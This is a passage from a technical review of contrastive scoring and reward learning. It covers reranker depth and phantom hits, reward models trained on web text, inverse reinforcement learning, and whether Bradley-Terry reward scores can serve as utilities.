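| It did so, and was best at the greatest depth | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| It did so, but was worse than the retriever at the greatest depth | 53.3% | 44.4% |

The rerankers sometimes placed clearly irrelevant documents near the top, errors that Jacob and colleagues call phantom hits. For a claim about how a compound binds to an ion channel, one reranker moved a trial of exercise for older people from 3,646th in the retriever's ranking to third. It moved the relevant paper from first to 35th. Jacob and colleagues checked examples by hand and concluded that unlabeled relevant documents did not cause the drop in quality.

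Even a very low rate of phantom hits would be enough to cause this. If a reranker gives a very high score to 1 in 1,000 irrelevant documents, 50 candidates contain 0.05 phantom hits on average, but 5,000 contain 5, enough to fill half of the top ten. Meanwhile, each additional batch of candidates contains fewer relevant documents, because the retriever has already put most of them near the top. Sorting by the reranker's score alone also ignores the fact that the retriever ranked a document 3,646th. Jacob and colleagues compare the decline to best-of-N selection from a language model, where a large N can favor responses that score well because of errors in the reward.

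They suspect that rerankers are trained on too few negatives. In one pair of models, the retriever was trained with 16,384 random negatives per query and the reranker with only 4. This is consistent with the result that the optimal score is the same for any number of negatives, because that result assumes unlimited data. When training is limited, using 4 negatives at a time exposes the reranker to far fewer strange documents. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training rerankers with different numbers of negatives.

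Results did keep improving as the number of candidates rose from 50 to 1,000 when a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o mini, ordered the documents in overlapping groups of 20. This test used only one retriever and no more than 1,000 documents, so it isn't clear whether the method would avoid the decline at 5,000.

Later studies, mostly at much smaller depths, had mixed results. *BRIGHT+* (2025) reports that a small reranker made little difference with 10 candidates and made results worse with 100. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the gains leveled off or reversed after 30 documents on one dataset and 40 on another, but that reranker reads all the candidates at once, so the long input may be the cause. Tatar and Şener found only small, uncertain changes between 50 and 100 candidates. *RidgeRank* (2026), which tests rerankers on images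 of document pages, shows no marked decline up to 100 candidates. One version of its own method rose steadily from 63.7 to 70.2 on a 100-point scale, and another peaked at 71.1 with 20 candidates and ended at 70.5.

The best depth also varies between queries. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, used a language model to judge the results for 1,000 web queries, with up to 1,000 reranked documents each. As depth increased, results kept improving for some queries, leveled off early for some and got worse for others. Choosing the best depth for each query in hindsight improved the results by more than 7% and cut the average depth to a fifth. Because of the hindsight, this choice could never do worse than full reranking, and part of the 7% may be luck. With a stronger retriever, the best depth averaged about 20.

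In these studies, rerankers from around 2024 often failed when they had to score thousands of documents, most of them unlike the hard candidates they were probably trained on. With up to 100 candidates, whether more candidates hurt depends on the reranker and the data.

### Reward models trained on web text

The same kind of training can produce a reward model without any human labels. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage in two, using the first part as the prompt and the second as the preferred response. The second parts of the other passages in the batch served as rejected responses, so a batch of 32 passages gave 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. They trained on these with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty on squared scores to keep the scores near zero.

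Without the penalty, the optimal score is log[p(y|x)/p(y)] plus a constant for each prompt, by the derivation above. It measures how much more likely a continuation is after this prompt than on average across prompts. The training data doesn't label continuations as correct or helpful, and the only signal of either is that web text tends to continue sensibly.

Even so, training on 11 million tokens of this data (a token is a word or part of a word) improved a 3-billion-parameter model by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response, and by up to 16.1 points on its math questions. Both gains are over the same model before reward training. Harder negatives helped a great deal. The average gain was 7.7 points when passages could break mid-sentence and many negatives came from the same web page as the prompt, but 0.8 when splits had to respect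 sentence boundaries and the negatives came from unrelated pages. Increasing the batch size from 8 passages to 32 raised the gain from 1.0 point to 7.7.

A control whose reward model had received no reward training weakens the evidence from reinforcement learning. Training a 3-billion-parameter language model against a 7-billion-parameter version of the reward model raised the language model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 26.8% to 42.0%. Training against the control raised it to 39.9%, and training against a strong reward model that had learned from curated preferences raised it to 43.9%. Across two language models and two math datasets, learning from web text added 0.7 to 2.1 points over the control.

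In best-of-N selection on grade-school math problems, accuracy with the penalty on large scores rose with N and then leveled off. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of choosing at random. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt can't change which answer wins, so the penalty must have helped by changing the gaps between scores. Fan and colleagues suggest that it removed occasional answers with wildly inflated scores, which would be the counterpart of phantom hits.

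### Scoring actions by the goals they reach

In reinforcement learning, a contrastive score can estimate how likely an action is to lead to a goal. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on recordings of an agent's behavior. Each positive example pairs a situation s and an action a with a state the agent reached later in the same recording, with sooner states more likely to be chosen. Each negative pairs them with a state that followed some other, randomly chosen situation and action. The model classifies every pair separately as real or random, and its optimal score for a goal g is

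f(s, a, g) = log[p(g|s, a)/p(g)],

where p(g|s, a) is the probability of reaching the goal after taking the action, with later arrivals counting for less, and p(g) is how often the agent reaches that goal overall.

This score is also pointwise mutual information, but here dividing by the frequency doesn't change the ranking. The agent compares actions for one fixed goal, so p(g) is the same for all of them, and the action with the highest score is the one most likely to reach the goal. A retrieval system, in contrast, compares documents with different frequencies. An agent that used these scores to choose between goals would make the same mistake as the search system that ranked document 2 first.

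With InfoNCE, the arbitrary constant added to the log-ratio can depend on both the situation and the action. Suppose one action has a ratio of 4 and another a ratio of 2, so their log-ratios are 1.39 and 0.69. If training adds 1 to every score for the second action and nothing to the first's, the second action scores 1.69 and the agent picks the worse action. When Eysenbach and colleagues use InfoNCE, they add a penalty that pushes the constant toward zero. Their main method, which classifies pairs separately, doesn't need this penalty.

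Of four methods tested on simulated robot tasks, only that one solved the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another. With only camera images as input, the method succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, but the alternatives made no progress on either. A method that estimated p(g|s, a) directly, instead of the ratio, did best in a maze where the goal was a pair of coordinates. Ratios were more useful when goals were complex, such as whole images, because a classifier can learn to tell real pairs from random ones without modeling every detail of a future state.

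The estimated probability describes the mixture of policies that pursued many different goals while collecting the data, not the best policy for a given goal. Choosing the highest-scoring action improves on the behavior of those policies, and the agent can then collect new data and train again.

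## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would make an expert's actions sensible, whether the expert is driving a route, moving a robot arm or writing an answer. Ng and Russell published early methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward function for a task. An agent that knows the reward can work out new actions when its surroundings change, whereas actions copied from the expert may fail.

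Many reward functions explain the same behavior. If every outcome has a reward of 0, every action is optimal, including the expert's. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another trivial answer, which gives a positive reward to whatever the expert did and 0 to everything else. Ng and Russell chose the reward function that put the expert furthest ahead of the alternatives. That works poorly when the expert makes mistakes, because there may be no reward function that puts the observed behavior clearly ahead.

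### Rewards as negative energies

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes by assuming that experts choose better trajectories more often, but not always. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a route through a city. If chance plays no part in what happens, the probability of trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

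where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories the expert could have taken. The total reward is therefore a negative energy. The formula follows from requiring the model's trajectories to match the expert's on average in certain features, such as miles of highway. Of all the distributions that meet this requirement, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which is the one least committed to any particular trajectory.

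Suppose a driver comes to the same fork on every trip and takes the highway 80% of the time and side streets 20% of the time. A reward of 0 everywhere no longer explains these choices, because it predicts an even split. The model fits if the highway's reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, just as a score gap of 1.39 fits annotators who prefer one response 80% of the time.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the log-likelihood for each weight is the expert's average for that feature minus the model's average. If the weight on highway use starts at 0, the model gives the highway a probability of 0.5. The expert's average is 0.8, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and training raises the weight to 1.39, where the two averages are equal.

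The model's averages and Z both require summing over every possible trajectory. With three choices at each of 50 intersections, there are about 7 × 10²³ routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backward from the destination and storing, for each road segment, the total exponentiated reward of all the ways to finish the trip. This requires a known map and a manageable number of states, which a robot with continuously varying joint angles doesn't have.

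"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. A rival model that applies the exponential rule at each intersection, instead of to whole routes, reached 77.7% at best. Learning from drivers clearly improved the predictions, but the choice between the two exponential rules made only a small difference.

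### Duplicate options and the scale of the reward

Exponential choice models also depend on which trajectories we count as separate options. *LESS is More* (2020) describes someone who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right by equally good paths. The model gives each side a probability of 0.5. If we add two more paths on the right that barely differ from the first, the model gives each of the four paths 0.25, so the probability of going left halves even though nothing about the person has changed.

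When we infer rewards from behavior, the error appears in the rewards instead. If the person still goes left half the time, the model can fit this only by giving the left path a reward log 3, or 1.10, higher than each path on the right. The exponential rule is based on Luce's axiom of choice, which describes decisions among clearly different options. *LESS is More* proposes a correction that accounts for how similar each trajectory is to the others.

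In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model that splits the probability evenly at each fork gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. They consider this a flaw because they think equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two overlapping routes are nearly the same to the driver, 50% for the separate one may be the better prediction. The reward function doesn't determine which prediction is better, because that depends on which routes the driver sees as distinct choices.

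The size of the recovered rewards also depends on how random we assume the driver's choices are, because a careless driver with strong preferences can have the same choice probabilities as a careful driver with weak ones. Suppose these probabilities are proportional to exp(reward/λ), where a higher temperature λ means more random choices. An 80–20 split then implies a reward gap of 1.39λ. The gap is 1.39 if λ is 1, as in Ziebart and colleagues' model, but 0.139 if λ is 0.1 and 13.9 if λ is 10.

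If we assume a perfectly rational driver, we can't infer the size of the gap, because even a tiny advantage would make the driver choose the highway every time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that we can infer how large the differences in reward are if the noise is exponential, but not with many other kinds of noise. They add that human demonstrators rarely follow the exponential rule exactly. We should therefore trust the gaps between learned rewards only as much as we trust our assumption about how demonstrators make mistakes.

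### Different rewards behind the same behavior

Even if we know the temperature, more than one reward function fits the driver's trips. One gives 1.39 for being on the highway. Another gives 1.39 for turning left and nothing for being on either road. Both predict the same 80–20 split, so recording more trips on the same roads won't distinguish them. But if roadworks swap the two turns, so that turning right leads to the highway, a driver with the first reward would mostly turn right, while a driver with the second would still mostly turn left.

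Cao and colleagues work out the full set of alternatives for an expert who applies the exponential rule at each step and takes future rewards into account. A reward function fits the expert's policy π exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible next states. The function v can assign any number to each state. With 100 states and four actions, the reward function has 400 values, of which the policy determines 300 and leaves 100 free.

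For a single response to a prompt, nothing follows the action, so only v(s) is left. This is the constant C(x) from preference learning. In longer tasks, the free numbers can also shift reward from a state to the action that leads to it, as in the driver example, which researchers call potential shaping.

One solution is to observe the expert in a second environment. Trips after the roadworks would distinguish the two rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the expert in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a single constant. The result assumes that the expert's reward stays the same and that we know the temperature.

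Skalse and colleagues show how badly a learned reward can transfer to a new environment if it depends on an action's outcome. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the outcomes average 1, as do rewards of 100 and −98, so the expert would behave the same way in either case. This ambiguity does no harm in the original environment, but if the action always leads to the second outcome in a new environment, the learned reward for it could be 1, −98 or any other number.

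Collecting more demonstrations in the same environment doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the imitation error, measured by KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Earlier guarantees shrank only as 1/√n. The squared error in the weights shrinks just as fast, but the paper's measure of that error ignores differences that don't affect behavior. With data from a million trips before the roadworks, we could better predict the driver's turns, but we still couldn't tell whether the driver likes highways or left turns.

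Other recent work accepts the ambiguity and looks for a reward that is simple or good enough. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the full set of rewards that fit a policy and prefers those with few nonzero values or a simple matrix structure. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as code, so a person could read it and notice that it rewards left turns, although other programs might fit the demonstrations equally well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers games in which one player responds to another. It looks only for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses, because a single pair of strategies may not reveal the responding player's exact reward.

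### Classifiers that separate experts from policies

When Z can't be computed, training a classifier can avoid the need for it. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) train a classifier to distinguish an expert's trajectories from those of the current policy. The policy then learns to produce trajectories that the classifier labels as the expert's, the classifier is retrained on the new trajectories, and the two steps repeat.

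Let p(τ) and q(τ) be the probabilities that the expert and the policy produce trajectory τ. If the training data contains equal numbers from each, the odds that τ came from the expert are p(τ)/q(τ), so the optimal classifier's log-odds are

log p(τ) − log q(τ).

This is the log-ratio from contrastive retrieval, with the policy's own trajectories as the negatives. Because the policy keeps changing, so do the scores. For the driver at the fork, they are:

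| Policy's probability of turning left | Log-odds for a left turn | Log-odds for a right turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| 0.8 (same as the driver) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.12 | 0.69 |

A left turn scores above zero while the policy turns left less often than the driver, and below zero when it turns left more often. These scores show how the policy should change, but they aren't a fixed utility for turning left. When the policy matches the driver, every score is zero, so a new policy trained on the saved final classifier would receive a reward of zero everywhere.

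For imitation alone, this isn't a problem. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), train a classifier of this kind on pairs of states and actions and keep only the policy. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. When the task was to make a simulated humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while directly copying the expert's actions never got above 60%. Copying needed less data on one task, reaching for a target, and GAIL needed a lot of practice in the simulator.

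Finn and colleagues build the policy's known probability q(τ) into the classifier, which learns a function f and uses f(τ) − log q(τ) as its log-odds. The optimal f is log p(τ), which stays the same as the policy changes. For the driver, f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for a left turn and log 0.2 = −1.61 for a right turn in every row of the table, so the gap is again 1.39.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) applies this to single actions, because classifying whole trajectories worked poorly in practice. Its method, AIRL, trains the policy on the log-odds, f − log π. Maximizing the average log-odds means maximizing the average of f plus the policy's entropy. But f still rewards the left turn instead of the highway, so it would mislead an agent after the roadworks.

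To separate the two, they restrict f to the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the reward they want to recover and h absorbs the shaping. Since g depends only on the current state, it is the same for both turns at the fork. The gap of 1.39 between the turns must then come from h, which, with γ close to 1, has to be 1.39 higher for the highway than for the side streets. On either road the driver can only continue to the end, so f is log 1 = 0 there. For f to be 0 on both roads, g must also be 1.39 higher on the highway, so the recovered reward is now attached to the road rather than the turn.

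Inverse reinforcement learning can recover the true reward, up to a constant, if that reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results and the states are sufficiently connected. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that in environments with chance events, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when any shaping that varies between states would make the reward depend on the action somewhere.

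Fu and colleagues tested transfer by training on a simulated four-legged robot and then disabling and shrinking two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with −59 for GAIL's original policy and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The recovered reward was useful, but much worse than the true one. A state-only reward also can't directly penalize effort, for example, and the restriction can lower performance even when the robot stays the same. On a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with a state-only reward.

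### A probability for each reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't settle on one reward function. They give every candidate a probability, so here the hypotheses are about the reward function itself. Starting from a prior probability P(R), they update on each observed action using

P(a|s, R) ∝ exp(αQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward, under R, of taking action a and acting optimally afterward. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well and is the inverse of a temperature.

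Take the earlier case in which users want brevity with probability 0.7 and thoroughness with probability 0.3. Suppose an expert who knows what they want can write a short or a long answer. The brevity reward gives 1 to the short answer and 0 to the long one, and the thoroughness reward does the reverse. With α at 1, the expert would write the long answer with probability 0.27 under the first reward and 0.73 under the second. If we see a long answer, Bayes' rule gives

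P(thoroughness | long answer) = 0.3 × 0.73 / (0.3 × 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.27) = 0.54.

Each long answer adds α to the log-odds of thoroughness. A second long answer would therefore raise the probability to 0.76, while a single one from an expert we trusted more, with α = 3, would raise it to 0.90. If α were 0, the expert would choose at random, and we would learn nothing from the choice.

An agent that has to act on these probabilities can use the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. After one long answer, the average reward is 0.54 for a long answer and 0.46 for a short one, so the agent should write a long one. The agent is still nearly undecided between two opposite rewards, which the full set of probabilities shows but the average alone doesn't.

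There are too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk, updating the optimal policy when a step changes it. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than the estimates from Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also show that when the expert is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that favors values near zero.

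When two reward functions predict the same behavior, observing that behavior doesn't change their relative odds from the prior. Suppose we start out thinking the driver is nine times as likely to value the highway as to value left turns. Before the roadworks, each trip has the same probability under both rewards, so the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million trips. After the roadworks, a right turn onto the highway has probability 0.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so observing a single one raises the odds to 36 to 1.

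### Rewards from expert text

These results apply directly to language models. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, so the next state is deterministic. Fine-tuning on expert-written responses raises their probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy this way is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with the reward beta log π(a|s), where beta is the weight on entropy. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for language models, recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model, and uses these rewards, measured against a baseline, for further reinforcement learning.

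The fine-tuned model therefore already contains a reward function, but this function reflects how often experts write each response. Maximizing it with the original weight on entropy gives the fine-tuned model back. Halving the weight turns an 80–20 split between two responses into 94–6, which is an improvement only if the response experts write more often is also better.

Duplicates matter here too, because most answers can be worded in many ways. Suppose experts give each of two answers half the time. The first has 100 equally common wordings, so each has a probability of 0.005, while the second has only one wording, with a probability of 0.5. With beta at 1, each wording of the first answer gets a reward 4.6 lower than the second answer's, which is log(0.5/0.005), even though experts choose the two answers equally often.

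Dividing by a reference model's probability can correct for this. If the reference model also gives each answer half the probability and spreads the first answer's half evenly over its 100 wordings, the ratio is 1 for every wording of both answers. The log of this ratio can also measure evidence about who wrote a response. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) examines the case in which the new policy is exactly the reference model updated by Bayes' rule on some piece of evidence. The reward is then the pointwise mutual information between the response and that evidence, up to a scale factor and a constant for each context.

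For example, suppose the reference model describes text by everyone, experts write a tenth of that text, and the fine-tuned model describes only the experts' text. If a response has a probability of 0.01 under the reference model and 0.03 under the fine-tuned one, its reward is log 3, or 1.10, and the probability that an expert wrote it rises from 10% to 30%. No response can score above log 10, or 2.3, because that would put the probability above 100%. A real reference model is rarely such an exact mixture, so the log-ratio of two language models doesn't necessarily give a reliable probability that an expert wrote the response.

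## When may a reward score be treated as a utility?

The scores discussed so far are mostly log-odds or log-probabilities, up to an added constant. Reinforcement learning maximizes their average over the responses a policy might write. Taking this average treats the score as a utility, because the average ranks gambles between better and worse responses.

### What the axioms guarantee

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when an agent's preferences among gambles amount to maximizing an average. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, list the four axioms:

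- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as N, and N at least as good as K, then M is at least as good as K.
- Continuity: if N ranks between M and K, some gamble between M and K is exactly as good as N.
- Independence: if M is better than N, then a chance of M with K otherwise is better than the same chance of N with K otherwise.

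Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent ranks all gambles by their average utility under some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example of how to measure utility. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and are indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75, the average utility of the gamble.

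People often violate independence. In the Allais paradox, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people accept the risk of ticket 1 for a chance at the larger prize. The change affects both options equally, so no utility function for amounts of money can reproduce both choices. A user might likewise value the certainty of a decent answer for its own sake, and then no score for single responses would rank policies as the user does.

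Reinforcement learning also adds up an agent's rewards over many steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that adding rewards requires a further axiom, additivity, under which the advantage of one continuation over another doesn't depend on what came before. Preferences over conversations violate this axiom if a second worked example helps less than the first. Giving one reward to a complete response avoids the problem within that response.

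### Where Bradley-Terry scores fall short

Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify a single reward score, although essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold. People's preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, can be intransitive in complex cases and combine many qualities. Developers could reply that they want the system to have coherent preferences even if annotators don't. But they would still need utilities for that system, and for several reasons Bradley-Terry scores may not provide them.

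A utility function represents one agent's preferences, but developers usually fit a reward model to many people's choices. Two people may rank the holidays and all gambles between them identically, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The axioms provide no common unit for comparing how strongly the two feel, so averaging utilities across people requires an additional assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the Bradley-Terry form as an assumption about social choice as well as individual behavior once annotators differ.

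When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the scores also depend on which responses the annotators compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that if data is unlimited and each response's score can be set independently, training ranks responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn candidate. This is the Borda rule from voting theory. A bland response can therefore score higher than a response that a majority prefers to it.

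The most direct problem with treating a reward score as a utility is its scale. Annotators choose between finished responses, not gambles, so the size of a score gap depends on how consistently they choose rather than how much they care. Suppose 99.9% of people choose $1.01 over $1.00, and 99.9% choose $1.00 over nothing. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two comparisons gives both the same score gap, log 999 or about 6.9. If getting nothing scores 0, then $1.00 scores 6.9 and $1.01 scores 13.8. If these scores were utilities, a certain dollar would be only as good as an even chance of $1.01 or nothing. Almost everyone would take the dollar, because the gamble is worth about 50 cents on average.

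Averaging over annotators can hide strong preferences as well. Halpern and colleagues prove that populations with different average utilities can produce identical choice percentages. Suppose three quarters of annotators slightly prefer y, with a utility gap of 0.69, and the rest strongly prefer y′, with a gap of 10. If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the first group chooses y 67% of the time and the second almost never does, so y wins 50% of comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But the average utility gap is 0.75 × 0.69 − 0.25 × 10, or about −2, so y′ is much better on average.

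More consistent annotators don't necessarily help. Halpern and colleagues report a result for annotators whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose log-odds of choosing one response over another are η times the utility gap. If training optimizes the Bradley-Terry score without a KL penalty and η is large, then in the worst case the best response has at least roughly η times the average utility of the response that training selects. High consistency can be a problem because when people almost always choose the response they like better, their choices contain little information about how much better they like it.

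### Could consistency measure strength of preference?

Random utility theory is the best defense of treating scores as utilities. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone modeled each option as having a fixed value plus normally distributed noise, with people choosing whichever option seems better at the time. Duncan Luce later derived the exponential choice rule from an axiom, and the economist Daniel McFadden used it to estimate utilities from people's choices.

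The exponential rule follows if every option carries independent noise from the same Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such noise terms has a logistic distribution, so the probability of choosing option 1 is

P(1 over 2) = sigmoid((u₁ − u₂)/s),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities and s is the scale of the noise. The Bradley-Terry gap is then the utility gap divided by s. If s is the same for all comparisons, the scores are utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Consistency does measure strength of preference in this case, because noise is less likely to reverse a choice when more is at stake.

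The assumption of equal noise fails in the money example. Anyone can see that $1.01 is more than $1.00, so s is tiny for that comparison and the score gap is huge. The noise may also not be independent. Suppose 60% of people choose Cardiff over Bangkok, and 99.9% choose Bangkok plus one cent over Bangkok alone. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts odds of 666 to 1 that people choose Bangkok plus a cent over Cardiff. But most people who prefer Cardiff wouldn't change their minds for a cent. Whatever makes someone like or dislike Bangkok affects both Bangkok options, so their noise terms are almost identical.

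Even when noise is independent and equal, the shape of its distribution affects the utilities we infer. If people choose B over A 80% of the time and C over B 99.9% of the time, the utility gap between B and C is 5.0 times the gap between A and B under Gumbel noise, but only 3.7 times under Thurstone's normal noise. A gamble that gives C with probability 0.19 and A otherwise therefore has a higher expected utility than getting B for certain under Gumbel noise, but a lower one under normal noise. We can't tell from those two percentages alone which noise distribution is correct.

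Choices among gambles could test whether reward scores are utilities. Take responses A, B and C with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 2 and 5. We could offer people a choice between an assistant that always writes B and one that writes C with probability p and A otherwise. If the scores are utilities, a person should be indifferent when p is 0.4, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. A person who is indifferent only when p is 0.8 has a utility of 4 for B, on a scale where A is 0 and C is 5. Noise of any size leaves the point of indifference unchanged, as long as it favors neither assistant. We could also check whether people's choices satisfy the independence axiom by repeating the test with other responses and mixtures.

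*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that feedback about the strength of preferences produced models that people preferred and that scored higher on preference benchmarks. This suggests that ordinary comparisons leave out useful information, although ratings of strength need not be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities either. For future work, the paper suggests deriving ratings from choices among lotteries and asking what people would pay from a fixed budget. Halpern and colleagues mention using the time annotators take to choose, which is easier to collect.

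### Average reward or probability of winning?

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, the policy with the highest average score may not be the one people prefer most often. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 0 | log 9 = 2.20 | log 2 = 0.69 |
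| Chance that response 3 beats it | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 |

One policy writes response 1 with probability 2/3 and response 2 with probability 1/3, for an average score of 2.20/3 = 0.73. Another policy always writes response 3, which scores 0.69. The second policy has a lower average score but beats the first with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99, or about 50.5%.

The two measures disagree only because Munos and colleagues restrict the choice to policies that make response 1 exactly twice as likely as response 2. Without this restriction, always writing response 2 is best by both measures. The restriction is artificial, but they point out that a KL penalty can have a similar effect by keeping a policy close to fixed proportions.

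The margin in their example is tiny, but it can be larger. If the scores of the three responses were 0, 15 and 4, the same mixture would average 5, one more than response 3, yet response 3 would win 65% of comparisons against it. The average score rises in proportion to a response's lead, but the probability of winning can't exceed 1. The mixture is better if the scores are utilities, but response 3 is better if the aim is to write the response people choose more often.

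For a fixed opponent, the probability of winning can serve as a utility, because a policy's chance of winning is the average of its responses' chances. But if we compare policies with one another, the preferences may not be transitive. Munos and colleagues give an example in which nine responses have qualities from 1 to 9 and the better response always wins. One policy chooses equally among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

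Munos and colleagues therefore train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the nine-response example without restrictions, that policy always writes response 9. When preferences between responses form a cycle, the policy may mix several of them. This method avoids treating gaps between Bradley-Terry scores as utilities, but it counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

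### Rewriting a utility as a log-probability

The readings may be interchangeable, according to a mathematical argument in *A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009). Ortega and Braun require that rewards be real numbers, that more probable events have higher rewards, and that rewards add up. For example, the reward for coffee and a croissant must equal the reward for coffee plus the reward for a croissant given that you have coffee. The corresponding probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns products into sums. Ortega and Braun prove that the reward for an event with probability P must be k log P for some positive constant k. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) derives the same rule for differences in utility and treats the constant as a conversion factor between utility and information.

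We can also start from a utility u(y) and construct a probability distribution:

m(y) = exp(αu(y))/Z,

where α is any positive number and Z is the sum of exp(αu) over all outcomes. Then log m(y) = αu(y) − log Z. This only rescales the utility and adds a constant, so it ranks all gambles the same way.

An efficient code needs about −log₂ m(y) bits to describe an outcome y that has probability m(y) under a model m. If the model's log-probabilities are the utilities, maximizing expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimizing the expected number of bits. John Wentworth, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, describes expected utility maximization this way.

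For utilities of 0, 2 and 5 and α = 1, the three outcomes need 7.29, 4.41 and 0.08 bits. A 50/50 gamble between the first and third outcomes needs 3.69 bits on average, less than the 4.41 for the second. The gamble also has a higher expected utility, 2.5 against 2.

One objection is that Z must be finite. Ortega and Braun assume a countable set of outcomes and an upper limit on their values, but these assumptions don't guarantee a finite Z. If infinitely many outcomes have the same utility, no probability distribution can give all of them the same positive probability. The objection matters less for language models than for a general theory of agents, because there are only finitely many responses up to a maximum length.

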